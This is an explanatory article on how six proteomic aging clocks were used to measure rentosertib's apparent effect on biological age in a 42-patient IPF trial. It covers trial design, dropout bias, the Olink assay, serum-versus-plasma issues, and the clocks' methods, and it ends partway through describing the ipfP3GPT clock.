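# How aging clocks were used to measure rentosertib's effect on biological age

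## The drug, the trial and the idea of an aging clock

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a progressive scarring of the lungs with no known cause. In September 2026 its developer, Insilico Medicine, and academic collaborators reported that six aging clocks gave younger ages for patients on the drug than for patients on placebo, with shifts of about three years on some clocks. These clocks are statistical models that calculate an age in years from blood protein levels. The blood came from 42 people in a 12-week trial designed mainly to test whether patients could tolerate the drug.

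### The disease and the enzyme

In IPF, fibroblasts, the cells that build the tissue's supporting framework, multiply and deposit so much collagen and other structural protein that the lungs scar. Most patients are over 60. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) puts median survival without treatment at two to three years. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose team led the trial, gives a mean of three to four years after diagnosis. The drugs nintedanib and pirfenidone, which US regulators approved in 2014, slow the decline in lung function but do not reverse it. Doctors track that decline by measuring forced vital capacity (FVC), the volume of air in millilitres that a person can forcefully breathe out after a full breath.

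Rentosertib inhibits an enzyme called TNIK (TRAF2- and NCK-interacting kinase). Kinases change the behaviour of other proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them. TNIK is linked to several of the signalling pathways that drive fibrosis, and *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a 2026 review, describes it as a point where scar-promoting signals converge before fibroblasts become active. Cancer researchers had studied TNIK for years and already made inhibitors of it, but nobody had tried it as a drug target in IPF.

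### What the software did

Insilico identified TNIK as a target using PandaOmics, its software for ranking possible drug targets. Ren and colleagues gave the program molecular data from the tissue of IPF patients, maps of how proteins interact, and text from papers, grant applications and trial records. Several algorithms each produced a ranked list of genes, and the team combined the scores. The researchers then chose filters that kept only kinases that a small molecule could plausibly block and that had some novelty as targets. TNIK ranked first. Because of the novelty filter, it was not ranked against the best-studied targets in the disease.

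The team had checked the ranking method by training its models on data published before a cut-off date and testing whether they predicted the targets drug companies took up afterwards.

A second program, Chemistry42, generated the molecules. The team pointed it at the pocket where TNIK binds ATP, the cell's usual phosphate donor, and required each candidate to form a hydrogen bond at a particular spot and reach into a cavity behind it, where kinases differ more from one another. Chemists made and tested the selected compounds. The early ones bound TNIK tightly, but they dissolved poorly and liver preparations cleared them too fast. Another round of optimization produced INS018_055, now called rentosertib, about 18 months after the search for a target began. In laboratory tests, the drug inhibited TNIK more strongly than any other kinase. At somewhat higher concentrations, it also inhibited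 several others, most of which also have roles in fibrosis.

Ren and colleagues describe a discovery process in which people chose the filters and the binding pocket, and chemists found and fixed faults in the first compounds. *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico Medicine's account accompanying the trial results, therefore overstates AI's role when it describes the target and the drug design as "discovered entirely using artificial intelligence".

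TNIK had been linked to aging before the trial. Ren and colleagues noted that it had "independently" turned up as a target associated with several hallmarks of aging, a widely used list of the cellular changes that accumulate with age. That prediction also came from PandaOmics, so it is hardly independent confirmation. Insilico Medicine says it had built aging clocks into its search for targets, and that TNIK repeatedly appeared as a strong predictor of age across published clocks based on gene activity or on DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA). In replies to referees, printed in Nature Biotechnology's *Peer Review File*, the company's scientists also cite earlier work in which rentosertib kept cultured human cells from becoming senescent, a state in which damaged cells stop dividing and release inflammatory proteins.

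The aging hypothesis came before the blood results. But it rests largely on Insilico's own software and experiments, and the trial's designers did not set out to test it.

### The phase 2a trial

Phase 2a trials are small, early tests in patients, mostly of dose and safety. Investigators in China randomly assigned 71 people with IPF to four groups: 18 took 30 mg once daily, 18 took 30 mg twice daily, 18 took 60 mg once daily and 17 took placebo. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and neither patients nor investigators knew who was in which group. Taking 30 mg twice daily gives the same daily total as taking 60 mg once, but the single 60 mg dose produces a peak concentration in the blood two to three times as high.

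Sources differ slightly on the number of trial sites and the dates, but these differences don't affect the results. The Rundown's *Insilico’s AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients* (2026) gives 21 sites and dates of July 2023 to June 2024, whereas Insilico Medicine reports 22 sites and says the last patient finished in August 2024.

According to the sponsor's entry in the US trial registry, *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis (IPF)* (2023), patients had to be at least 40 years old, in stable condition, and able to breathe out at least 40% of the volume predicted for a healthy person. They could stay on nintedanib or pirfenidone if their treatment had not changed for eight weeks, and about half of those enrolled were taking one of the two. The primary outcome was the share of patients with at least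 one adverse event that began during treatment. Secondary outcomes included FVC, walking distance, cough and several other measures. None of the listed outcomes concerns aging, but the investigators did collect serum for exploratory protein measurements, meant to show how the drug worked and which patients might respond to it.

Mean FVC rose by 98.4 mL over the 12 weeks in the group on 60 mg once daily (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 mL). In the placebo group it fell by 20.3 mL, with an interval from a loss of 116.1 mL to a gain of 75.6 mL. A rise is unusual in IPF and is the main reason for the interest in the drug. The estimates are rough, though. The two mean changes differ by about 119 mL, with a margin of error of roughly 130 mL if the groups are treated as independent, so this simple comparison does not quite rule out there being no difference.

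Excluding one outlier from the placebo group also roughly triples its average loss, to 62.3 mL, which makes the drug look better by comparison. Insilico Medicine published a version of the FVC analysis that omitted two people, one on placebo and one on 30 mg once daily, because their readings had differed by more than 600 mL between screening and baseline. Differences that large before treatment make it hard to know those patients' true starting FVC.

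Adverse events occurred at similar rates in all four groups, but 16 participants stopped treatment early. According to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*, seven of them stopped because of liver toxicity, and four of those were also taking nintedanib. Diarrhea was another leading cause. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, a 2026 survey of IPF drugs, describes the liver problems and diarrhea as rare, but about one patient in ten stopped treatment because of liver toxicity alone. These withdrawals also matter for the aging result, because that analysis could include only people who completed the trial.

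Rentosertib entered phase 3 in July 2026. That trial should settle whether the drug helps the lungs, but it will not settle whether the drug affects aging.

### What an aging clock computes

Biological age is an estimate, in years, of how old a body appears from its measured state. Two people born on the same day can have different biological ages because their physical condition can be very different. There is no agreed way to measure biological age directly, so nobody can check an aging clock against a true value.

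A proteomic clock estimates a person's age from the levels of many proteins in their blood. To build one, researchers measure those levels in thousands of people of known age, then use a computer to work out how much weight to give each protein so that the predicted ages are as close as possible to the real ones. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), for example, trained clocks on 43,616 participants in UK Biobank, a British study of about half a million volunteers, and tested them on 3,977 people in China and 800 in the United States.

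The arithmetic is simple in a linear clock. Take an invented one with three proteins. It starts from a constant of 40 years, then adds 6 years for each unit of protein A and 3 years for each unit of protein B, and subtracts 4 years for each unit of protein C. Suppose a 66-year-old patient gives blood before treatment and again four weeks later:

| | Weight (years per unit) | Level at baseline | Years added | Level at week 4 | Years added |
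|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | 40 | | 40 |
| Protein A | +6 | 3.5 | 21 | 3.0 | 18 |
| Protein B | +3 | 4.0 | 12 | 4.0 | 12 |
| Protein C | −4 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Predicted age | | | 71 | | 68 |

At baseline the predicted age is 71. The age gap is predicted age minus years since birth, which is 71 − 66 = 5 years. Four weeks later the predicted age is 68, so the change in predicted age is −3 years.

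All of that change comes from protein A. If scarred lungs release A, a drug that calms the scarring will lower it, and the predicted age will drop by three years whether or not anything else in the body has changed. If A tracks a process that runs through every organ, the same drop would suggest a change throughout the body. The clock's calculation is the same in both cases. Real clocks use many more proteins, which makes a shift harder to trace but does not remove the ambiguity. *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows* (Öz, 2026) is therefore right to say that patients' blood profiles came to "look" younger.

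Four of the six clocks in the rentosertib study are age-trained, meaning that their builders fitted them to predict years since birth. A model that did this perfectly would return 66 for every 66-year-old, whether they ran marathons or needed oxygen. Every age gap would be zero, and the model would contain no information about health beyond what a person's age already provides. An age-trained clock is therefore useful only if some of its errors reflect the state of the body. Other errors come from laboratory noise or from proteins that vary between people for reasons unrelated to aging, so a smaller average error does not guarantee a better measure of biological age.

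The other two clocks are mortality-trained, meaning that their builders fitted them to predict risk of death. They give the most weight to proteins that distinguish people who died sooner from people of similar age who lived on. The predicted risk can then be converted to years, so someone whose risk matches that of a typical 80-year-old gets a predicted age of 80. This makes predicted age relevant to patients, but it also means that a serious illness raises it directly. The researchers told referees that they had expected the mortality-trained clocks to give IPF patients ages far above their real ones, because median survival with the disease is only three to four years. Similarly, a drug that made those patients less ill could lower their predicted age without affecting aging in general.

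### Who carried out the aging study

Alex Zhavoronkov, the founder and co-CEO of Insilico, is the corresponding author of the aging study. His co-authors include Insilico employees as well as academics, some of them at Harvard. Insilico also owns the drug and sponsored the trial that supplied the blood. Some of the study's authors had built clocks that it tested. Different groups developed the six clocks, but not all of those groups were independent of the people running the comparison, so The Next Web's description of the clocks as "independently built" needs qualification.

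None of this makes the measurements wrong, and peer review did restrain the claims. In the title of an earlier draft, the authors claimed that the trial data showed "Attenuation of Aging Signatures". After the referees objected, the authors wrote that they had turned the paper from "a report on clinical age reversal" into a template for adding aging clocks to trials of disease treatments. In the file released by Nature Biotechnology, one referee was satisfied that they had met the objections "mainly by backtracking on their claims". Zhavoronkov has been less guarded in public. He told The Next Web that adding three years to everyone's life would be worth "trillions of dollars in productivity and savings".

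In April 2024, the trial's registry entry listed no plan to share data on individual patients. Insilico has since deposited the protein measurements with the China National Center for Bioinformation and released its analysis code, so outsiders can check the work.

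## The blood samples and the protein measurements

### From 71 patients to 42

The aging analysis used blood from 42 of the 71 people in the trial, whose average age was 67. Each of them had completed the trial, had an exact age on record and had given written consent for molecular research. The exact age matters because an approximate one would make the age gap less precise.

Withdrawals explain a good part of the reduction in participants, though The Next Web attributes all of it to consent. Sixteen people stopped early, leaving 55, so roughly 13 who finished must have lacked consent or an exact age. One referee gave the group sizes as 11, 11, 11 and 9, without saying which group had 9, so every group had lost between about a third and a half of its members.

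The researchers changed their description of the selection during peer review. In an early reply, printed in the Nature Biotechnology file, they wrote that the 42 had "completed the trial without severe adverse events requiring discontinuation" and had protein data from every visit, and that the trial protocol had set these rules in advance. Another referee objected that leaving out people who reacted badly to the drug could bias the results toward benefit. The researchers then called their earlier description "imprecise" and gave the criteria as completion, exact age and consent. They reported that six of the 42 had had adverse events of grade 3 or higher, two of them on placebo. Insilico Medicine describes events of that grade as life-threatening or requiring hospitalization.

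This correction answers only part of the objection. A severe adverse event did not in itself disqualify anyone, and the main results held when the authors left those six people out. But patients who quit because of such an event, including the seven who stopped because of liver toxicity, had not completed the trial and so were excluded under either wording. The claim about the protocol is also less reassuring than it looks, because the authors made it about their original list, which did not mention exact age. They did not repeat it in their later replies.

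### Why leaving out the dropouts can mislead

Random assignment makes groups alike on average at the start of a trial, even in traits that nobody has measured. It can't keep them alike once people begin to leave, because the treatment can affect who leaves.

Suppose a drug has no effect on aging but harms the liver. Each group in the trial has 18 people. Nine are getting sicker, and their predicted age will rise by two years during the trial whether they take the drug or placebo. The other nine are stable, and their predicted age will not change. Everyone on placebo finishes, so the average change in that group is +1 year. On the drug, six of the nine worsening patients feel too ill to continue. The remaining three worsening patients and nine stable ones have an average change of 6 ÷ 12 = +0.5 years. Predicted age seems to rise half a year less on the drug than on placebo, but only because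 the drug made some of the sickest patients drop out.

Comparing each patient with their own baseline does not remove this bias, because patients who leave may have been changing differently from those who stay. Every figure in the example is already a change within one person.

In the real trial, the absence of patients with liver problems could have made the drug look better than it was, if those patients were frail, or hidden part of its effect, if they were the ones who responded to it most strongly. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, reported at least one adverse event in 15 of 18 patients on 30 mg twice daily, 15 of 18 on 60 mg once daily, 13 of 18 on 30 mg once daily and 12 of 17 on placebo. Although these rates are similar, the groups could still have lost different kinds of patients.

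Analysing every available sample, including those patients gave before they quit, would have partly solved this problem. A patient who left in week 8 could still have been included in the week 4 comparison.

Dropout seems unlikely to explain why some clocks' readings drifted back toward baseline after week 4, though the referee who raised the selection problem also suggested that it might. If all 42 patients had data from every visit, as the authors' early reply indicates, the averages at weeks 4 and 12 come from the same people.

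### Four samples in 12 weeks

The protein data come from blood taken at baseline and at weeks 2, 4 and 12, which makes 168 samples if nobody missed a visit. When a referee asked about week 8, the authors replied that they had profiled proteins only at the visits fixed in advance, so they had no week 8 data to add.

The gap between the week 4 and week 12 samples covers two-thirds of the treatment period. The clocks generally showed their largest shifts at week 4 and smaller ones at week 12. Those readings could come from a shift that peaked at week 4 and faded slowly, or from one that kept growing until week 7 and then fell quickly. The "week 4 peak" is therefore the largest of three readings, and the true peak could have come at another time.

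The schedule also has no sample from after treatment ended. Such a sample would have shown whether predicted ages went back up once the drug had left the body, which would help to distinguish a temporary chemical response from a lasting change. Each visit had only one blood draw, so a passing infection can raise a patient's inflammatory proteins in that visit's sample and, in a group of 11, noticeably move the average.

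### How the assay measures proteins

The researchers used Olink Explore 3072, a commercial assay that measures about 3,000 proteins at once by converting each into a piece of DNA that a sequencing machine can count. It needs very little blood: an earlier version for 1,536 proteins uses 2.8 microlitres. Two papers from other fields, *Basal cell adhesion molecule (BCAM) promotes mesothelial-to-mesenchymal transition and tumor angiogenesis* and *Healthy Aging Metabolomic and Proteomic Signatures Across Multiple Physiological Compartments*, set out the procedure:

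1. For each protein there are two antibodies, which attach to different parts of the same molecule. Each antibody carries a short strand of DNA.
2. When both antibodies attach to one protein molecule, their strands come close enough to pair up. An enzyme extends the paired strands into a longer piece of DNA whose sequence serves as a barcode for that protein.
3. Technicians copy the barcodes many times using PCR, the standard method for multiplying DNA. In a further round of copying they add a tag that identifies the blood sample.
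4. A sequencing machine reads the barcodes and tags, and software counts how often each combination occurs.
5. The software corrects the counts for variation within and between runs, using control reactions, and converts them to a unit called NPX (Normalized Protein eXpression).

Using a pair of antibodies makes the test more specific. An antibody that sticks to the wrong protein usually produces no barcode, because its partner is not beside it.

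NPX is a logarithmic unit to base 2, so a rise of one unit means the protein has doubled, and a difference of d units corresponds to a ratio of 2^d. In the invented clock described earlier, protein A fell from 3.5 to 3.0 between baseline and week 4. If those levels are in NPX, the ratio is 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, so the three-year drop in predicted age came from a 29% fall in protein A.

The clock responds to proportional changes in protein levels. Halving the level of a scarce protein changes predicted age as much as halving the level of an abundant one, if both have the same weight in the clock.

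NPX is also a relative unit, with no fixed conversion to grams or molecules. It can show whether the same protein rose or fell between samples. Antibody pairs differ in how efficiently they produce barcodes, so values for two different proteins are not comparable, as *Early prediction of spontaneous preterm birth before 34 gestational weeks* cautions. A reading of 5 for one protein and 3 for another does not mean that the blood contains more of the first.

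### Why there were 2,841 proteins

The assay measures fewer distinct proteins than the number in its name. *Acute Impact of Nonoptimal Ambient Temperatures on Plasma Levels of 3000 Proteins*, a study of Chinese adults, puts the count at 2,923. Six proteins appear in four panels each to check consistency, and researchers normally keep one reading per protein.

The rentosertib dataset has 2,841 proteins, 82 fewer. Quality filtering probably accounts for the difference, since other teams using the assay have lost proteins that way. The number lost depends on how strictly a team filters. *Interrogating the plasma proteome of repetitive head impact exposure* started with 2,944 measurements, removed 18 repeats and then dropped 147 proteins that were too scarce to detect in more than half of the samples, which left 2,779.

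TNIK, the enzyme that rentosertib inhibits, is not on the panel, so the blood data cannot show directly whether the drug reached its target in these patients. The authors had to infer this from changes in other proteins. A referee asked them to confirm some of the important protein changes with a standard laboratory test of a different kind, but they replied in the Nature Biotechnology file that the trial protocol did not allow further experiments on the participants' samples. Every clock reading in the study therefore depends on a single assay.

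### Serum and plasma

This assay can use either plasma or serum. Plasma is the liquid that remains when technicians add a chemical to stop blood clotting and then spin out the cells. Serum is the liquid left after blood has clotted. Clotting uses up some proteins and causes platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, to release others they had stored.

The rentosertib samples were serum. The abstract of a draft had "plasma proteomics" while the text described serum samples. A referee noticed, and the authors changed the wording to "serum" throughout. The public data record, Insilico Medicine's *Proteomic for IPF patients plasma samples in INS018_055 phase 2a* (2025), still has "plasma" in the title and "serum" in the description. Olink's catalogue entry for the trial lists serum.

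The difference between serum and plasma matters because researchers built most of the clocks on plasma, including those based on UK Biobank. Junhao Wen (2025), for instance, used 2,448 plasma proteins from 43,498 UK Biobank participants to build clocks for separate organs. The Olink assay accepts either liquid, but the readings differ by an amount that varies from protein to protein. Serum contains much more PDGFB than plasma does, for example, because platelets store this protein and release it during clotting. PDGFB also promotes scarring, and the authors told referees it was "extremely important" in building aging clocks.

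Comparing each patient with their own baseline removes the constant part of this mismatch from the measured change, though not from the predicted ages. Suppose protein A in the invented clock always reads 0.5 NPX higher in serum than in plasma. At six years per unit, that adds three years to every prediction, so the patient's predicted age becomes 74 at baseline instead of 71, and 71 at week 4 instead of 68. The age gap at baseline becomes eight years instead of five, but the change is still −3 years.

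That cancellation requires a linear clock, because in a non-linear one the effect of a protein can depend on its starting level. It also requires the gap between serum and plasma to stay the same in NPX, which it will not do when platelets supply most of the protein in serum. For example, if 10 units of a protein are in the circulation and clotting adds another 90, a drug that halves the circulating amount lowers the plasma level from 10 to 5, a change of −1 NPX. The serum level falls only from 100 to 95, or −0.07 NPX. A clock that gives the protein a weight of six years per NPX would subtract six years based on plasma but less than half a year based on serum.

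Serum levels could also shift with no change in what was circulating, if a tube stood longer before processing at one visit than at another or if a patient's platelet count changed. Comparison with the placebo group partly guards against this. Staff did not know who was taking the drug, so careless handling should have affected all the groups about equally, although in groups this small it may not have. The comparison would not correct for a real effect of the drug on platelets.

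When a referee worried about differences between the study's samples and outside data, the researchers made a similar argument. They said they could compare patients' samples with the same patients' earlier samples or with the placebo group's, and that both were better baselines than any external population. This is largely right for measuring change.

### The deposited data

An Insilico employee submitted the protein measurements in December 2024, and the China National Center for Bioinformation released the record in March 2025 under accession number OMIX008341. The deposit accompanied the trial report and came well before the aging paper. Anyone can view the record, but researchers need permission to obtain the spreadsheet.

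At first the deposit contained little about the patients beyond age, FVC and protein levels. When a referee asked for an analysis that accounted for sex and disease severity, the authors replied that data regulations made both unavailable. Another referee asked for body mass index, partly because a fixed dose might be too low for heavier patients. The authors later obtained written permission to publish sex, body mass index and the grade of adverse events. Adding sex and body mass index to their statistical models made little difference. They also ran 54 tests for a link between body mass index and the change in predicted age. Three gave p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

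The additions the authors listed do not include disease severity. They had FVC, a partial substitute, but said in their early reply that measurements taken between the start and end of the trial were unavailable. Without those measurements, nobody can use this dataset to check whether the patients' lungs had already improved at week 4, when the clock readings changed most.

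## The four clocks trained to predict years since birth

The rentosertib study used four age-trained clocks: ProtAge, the age-trained version of OrganAge, ipfP3GPT and PAOPAC. They use different proteins and different kinds of model.

Insilico's team ran the clocks through proteoclock, a program it wrote to give them a common interface and has since released. In the peer review file for *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial* (2026), Zhavoronkov wrote that the team had included as many proteomic clocks as possible, "regardless of their performance", because it would have been dishonest to present only those that matched expectations. This was a sensible protection against choosing only clocks that made the drug look good, but it also meant that clocks could be included even if they performed poorly.

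Clock builders report accuracy in three ways. The correlation, r, measures how closely predicted ages follow real ones, and is 1 when the relationship is a perfect straight line. R² is the share of the variation in people's ages that the predictions explain. It is 0 for a model that predicts the average age for everyone, and roughly the square of r if predictions are not systematically too high or too low, so an r of 0.94 corresponds to an R² of about 0.88. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between predicted and real age, in years.

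A clock's R² depends on the spread of ages in the group tested as well as on the clock itself. If a clock's prediction errors had a standard deviation of three years, its R² would be about 0.87 in UK Biobank, where ages have a standard deviation of 8.2 years. In a group whose ages have a standard deviation of four years, its R² would be about 0.44.

### ProtAge

Argentieri, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Proteomic aging clock predicts mortality and risk of common age-related diseases*, built ProtAge using plasma from 45,441 UK Biobank participants aged 39 to 71, with an average age of 57. They trained the clock on 31,808 participants and tested it on the other 13,633. They started with 2,897 proteins from Olink Explore 3072, the assay used in the rentosertib trial.

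ProtAge uses gradient-boosted decision trees. Some accounts wrongly call it a deep-learning model, which would use a neural network with many layers. Argentieri and colleagues compared the trees with three neural networks and two kinds of linear model. The trees came second on the British test data but did best in China and Finland, and the team chose them because it cared more about how well the clock would work in other populations.

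A decision tree groups people using yes-or-no questions about protein levels, such as whether protein A is above 3.2, and assigns each group an age adjustment. The program fits one tree, calculates the remaining difference between each person's predicted and real age, fits another tree to those errors, and repeats. The team allowed up to 5,000 trees but stopped early if 20 more brought no improvement. The predicted age is the sum of all the adjustments.

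In the invented linear clock described earlier, half a unit less of protein A always took three years off the predicted age. Because ProtAge uses trees, the same fall changes its prediction only if it moves the patient across a threshold in at least one tree, and the size of the change can depend on other proteins. Trees are also less accurate for ages outside the training range, because every adjustment comes from people within it, so ProtAge will tend to give a 78-year-old a predicted age closer to 70.

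#### How the team chose the proteins

The team cut the 2,897 proteins to 204 with a method called Boruta, which tests each protein against decoys:

1. For every protein, the program makes a decoy by shuffling that protein's readings among the participants. The decoy has the same spread of values but no connection with age.
2. It fits a model to the real proteins and the decoys together.
3. It measures how far each one moves people's predicted ages, on average.
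4. It discards every real protein that does no better than the best decoy, then repeats the process until none fail.

The 204 remaining proteins predicted age about as well as the full set, and just 20 of them reached r = 0.89. Many blood proteins evidently carry overlapping information about age, so two clocks can agree about a person's age while relying on different proteins.

Seven of those 20 proteins, including elastin and a type of collagen, have roles in cell adhesion or the extracellular matrix, the structural material around cells. This makes the results harder to interpret in a study of lung fibrosis, a disease in which that material builds up. Argentieri and colleagues see matrix changes as a possible hallmark of aging, but in a patient with scarred lungs, levels of these proteins could also reflect the scarring.

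#### Tests in China and Finland

In the British test group, ProtAge reached r = 0.94 and R² = 0.88. The team then applied it, without refitting, to 3,977 people in the China Kadoorie Biobank and 1,990 in Finland's FinnGen study. The results were nearly as good, with r = 0.92 and R² = 0.82 in China and r = 0.94 and R² = 0.87 in Finland.

The Finns were mostly healthy and as young as 19, while the Chinese participants came from a study of heart disease, and 36% of them died during follow-up. The Chinese result is particularly useful here because the rentosertib patients were also Chinese and seriously ill, though with a different disease. In a preprint of the same work, Argentieri, Xiao and colleagues (2023) had fitted an earlier, 226-protein version to British and Chinese participants together, so the Chinese data could not serve as an outside test of that version, as they can for the published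 clock.

In these tests, the team rescaled each protein separately within each cohort, setting the lowest reading to 0 and the highest to 1, and then centred the values on the median. This removes any constant difference between laboratories, and would also remove one between serum and plasma. But it makes the scale depend on the most extreme readings in the group, which matters for anyone applying ProtAge to a small trial.

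If a protein's readings span 8 NPX in UK Biobank but only 4 NPX in the trial's samples, a fall of 0.5 NPX is about 0.06 on the UK Biobank scale and 0.125 on the trial's own scale. The same biological change would therefore be twice as large in the clock's input if the team used the trial's scale. Zhavoronkov does not say in his replies to the referees which scale the team used. The choice could enlarge or shrink a difference between drug and placebo, but it would not create one.

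#### What a high age gap predicts

The 5% of UK Biobank participants with the highest age gaps had predicted ages averaging 6.3 years above their real ages, while the lowest 5% averaged 6 years below. After adjusting for age, sex, smoking, weight and other factors, Argentieri and colleagues found that each extra year of age gap was associated with a 16% higher risk of Alzheimer's disease, a 12% higher risk of dementia of any kind and a 10% higher risk of chronic kidney disease. They estimated that the risk of death in the top 5% was 3.6 times that in the bottom 5%. They calculated this ratio by compounding the risk per year over the 12.3 years between the groups, which assumes that each year raises the risk by the same proportion.

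People with higher age gaps also had weaker grip, slower reactions and poorer lung function. Most of these associations remained among the 20,315 participants who were never diagnosed with any of the 26 diseases studied. ProtAge's errors therefore contain some information about health, not just laboratory noise. But all of this evidence compares different people, so it does not show that someone whose age gap falls will live longer or avoid disease.

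Age gaps differed little between sick and healthy people. Among participants aged 51 to 65, those with four or more of the diseases had an average gap 0.8 years higher than those with none, and in the 40-to-50 group the difference was 1.5 years. A three-year fall within weeks would be at least twice either difference. If ProtAge shifts that far in a trial, either the drug has had a remarkable effect or the clock is responding to something less common than ordinary differences in health, such as active fibrosis.

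#### Which ProtAge did Insilico run?

In *AI-driven toolset for IPF and aging research* (2025), Insilico scientists Galkin, Chen and colleagues said they could not compare their clock directly with ProtAge because its developers, Argentieri and colleagues, "had not deposited the weights", the fitted values needed to run it. Argentieri and colleagues had published their analysis code, but to run ProtAge from the code alone, another team would have to obtain UK Biobank data and fit the model again.

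By 2026 Insilico had a working ProtAge inside proteoclock, but it is unclear from Zhavoronkov's replies whether the company received the original model or built a new one from the published method. If Insilico built a new one, it would probably be about as accurate, but its decision trees would differ from the original's, so the Chinese and Finnish results would be only indirect evidence for the version used in the trial.

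### OrganAge

OrganAge is a family of clocks from Vadim Gladyshev's laboratory at Harvard. *Plasma protein-based organ-specific aging and mortality models unveil diseases as accelerated aging* (Goeminne, Vladimirova and colleagues, 2024) describes versions for the whole body and for separate organs, with each type fitted to both age and risk of death. Argentieri, ProtAge's lead author, is a co-author. According to the review *Genomic Perspective on Heterogeneity of Organs and Body Aging*, the team trained the clocks on about 45,000 UK Biobank participants. The team split the participants into fifths to test each model on people who weren't used to train it.

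#### Penalized linear regression

The age-trained OrganAge is a linear clock, like the invented one with three proteins. Choosing thousands of weights at once is hard because many proteins rise and fall together.

Suppose two proteins, A and B, have almost identical levels in everyone, and predicted age should rise by three years when both go up by one unit. Weights of 1.5 and 1.5 would do this, but so would 53 and −50. Ordinary regression minimizes only the errors in the training data, so it may produce the second pair if this fits some chance pattern slightly better. In a new patient whose A is 0.1 units higher but whose B is unchanged, the smaller weights add 0.15 years to the predicted age, while the larger ones add 5.3 years.

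Penalized regression prevents this by charging for large weights. Goeminne and colleagues used a form called the elastic net, which finds the weights w that make this total as small as possible:

sum of (real age − predicted age)² + λ × [α × sum of |w| + (1 − α) × sum of w²]

The number λ sets how heavily the program penalizes weights relative to errors, and α sets the balance between a penalty on the weights' absolute values and a penalty on their squares. In the example, the absolute values add up to 3 for the sensible pair and 103 for the extreme pair, so either penalty would rule out the extreme pair. The penalty on absolute values also pushes the weights of unhelpful proteins to exactly zero, which removes them from the clock. The penalty on squares spreads weight across similar proteins, because the squares of 1.5 and 1.5 add up to 4.5, whereas the squares of 3 and 0 add up to 9.

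Spreading the weight across many proteins makes a clock less sensitive to an error in any one of them. In an earlier analysis of 53,015 people, the team's whole-body model gave a non-zero weight to 2,246 of 2,920 proteins, about 11 times as many as ProtAge uses. A researcher can still calculate exactly how much each protein contributed to a shift, but the list of small contributions would be very long.

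#### Accuracy and outside tests

That whole-body model reached r = 0.93 in 10,603 people whose data the team had not used to fit it. The team also reported a mean error of 0.78 years, but this can't be compared with the other clocks' errors, which are about three times as large, because it was calculated from "normalized" errors. That apparently means errors divided by their own standard deviation, a calculation that gives about 0.8 for any bell-shaped set of errors, however accurate the clock is. A correlation of 0.93 implies an average error of about 2.4 years in UK Biobank.

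The outside test was much harder than ProtAge's. The team applied the model to 921 participants in a US heart study that had measured proteins with another company's assay, and only 27% of the model's proteins were available. The correlation with age fell to 0.57 at the participants' first visit and 0.56 at their fifth. It is mildly impressive that the clock worked at all with so many proteins missing, but the test provides little evidence of its accuracy on a full Olink panel from a new population.

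People with higher age gaps tended to have more heart failure, dementia and stroke, a weaker grip, and parents who died younger. Each standard deviation of age gap was associated with about a 35% higher risk of death. The increase for ProtAge is similar, at roughly 37%. Its published figures imply about 11% more risk per year of age gap and a standard deviation of about three years, and 1.11³ is 1.37. The comparison is rough because the two teams adjusted for different factors, but it gives no reason to think that either clock predicts survival much better than the other.

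#### Assigning proteins to organs

A blood sample contains proteins from all over the body, so to build a clock for one organ, researchers have to decide which proteins came from it. *Organ aging signatures in the plasma proteome track health and disease* (Oh et al., 2023) introduced the usual method, which uses measurements of gene activity in tissue from many organs. It assigns a protein to an organ if the protein's gene is at least four times as active there as in any other organ. For example, if a gene's activity is 60 units in the lung and 12 in the next most active organ, the ratio is 5 and the protein is assigned to the lung. If the second figure were 20, the ratio would be 3 and the protein would not be assigned to any organ.

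Of 4,778 proteins, 856 passed this test. Goeminne and colleagues applied the same fourfold rule to the Olink panel, again using gene activity from GTEx, a public database of human tissue. They then fitted a separate elastic net to each organ's proteins. *Organ-Specific Aging Analysis Reveals Disease Connections*, a news account of the work, reports 11 organs, including the lung, heart, liver, kidney and brain. Organ clocks generally predict age less well than the whole-body clock because they use fewer proteins.

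The name "OrganAge" therefore refers to more than one formula. The software package pyaging offers 46 OrganAge models for the full Olink panel. OmniAge's *Comprehensive Multi-Omic Aging Platform*, another collection of clocks, returns the mortality-trained type unless the user asks for the age-trained one.

The rentosertib team most likely used the whole-body version. Its main analysis had 54 comparisons (six clocks times three regimens times three later visits), so it could include only one age-trained OrganAge model. Zhavoronkov's replies never mention a particular organ, and a lung-only or liver-only clock would have needed some explanation. This inference matters because a lung clock would draw mainly on proteins from the organ that the drug was treating.

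### ipfP3GPT

Insilico built this clock itself, and fibrosis was part of its design. The paper by Galkin and colleagues has five authors, including Zhavoronkov, and all of them work for the company.

The name ipfP3GPT is confusing because it has been used for two different models. In the 2025 paper, the clock has no name, and "ipf-P3GPT" refers to a separate model. That model is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and it generates lists of genes whose activity should rise or fall with a disease or with age. The rentosertib study later used the name ipfP3GPT for the clock. The accuracy figures of 72% to 76% reported for ipf-P3GPT are for the transformer and don't measure age prediction.

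The gene-expression model listed 96 genes for IPF and 93 for aging in the lung, and only 15 were on both lists. About half of those 15 changed in opposite directions in IPF and aging. Galkin and colleagues concluded that IPF looks more like a disturbance of normal aging than a faster version of it. This is weak evidence, because the lists are a model's output and not measurements from patients. But if the conclusion is right, treating IPF is less like slowing aging than the case for rentosertib as an aging drug implies.

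#### How the clock includes fibrosis

The clock takes in 2,923 protein levels and passes them through three layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on the result. One branch of the network uses the 128 outputs of the third layer to predict the person's age. A second branch uses the same outputs to score four biological processes involved in fibrosis: signalling by TGF-β (a protein that promotes scarring), remodelling of the extracellular matrix, inflammation and oxidative stress.

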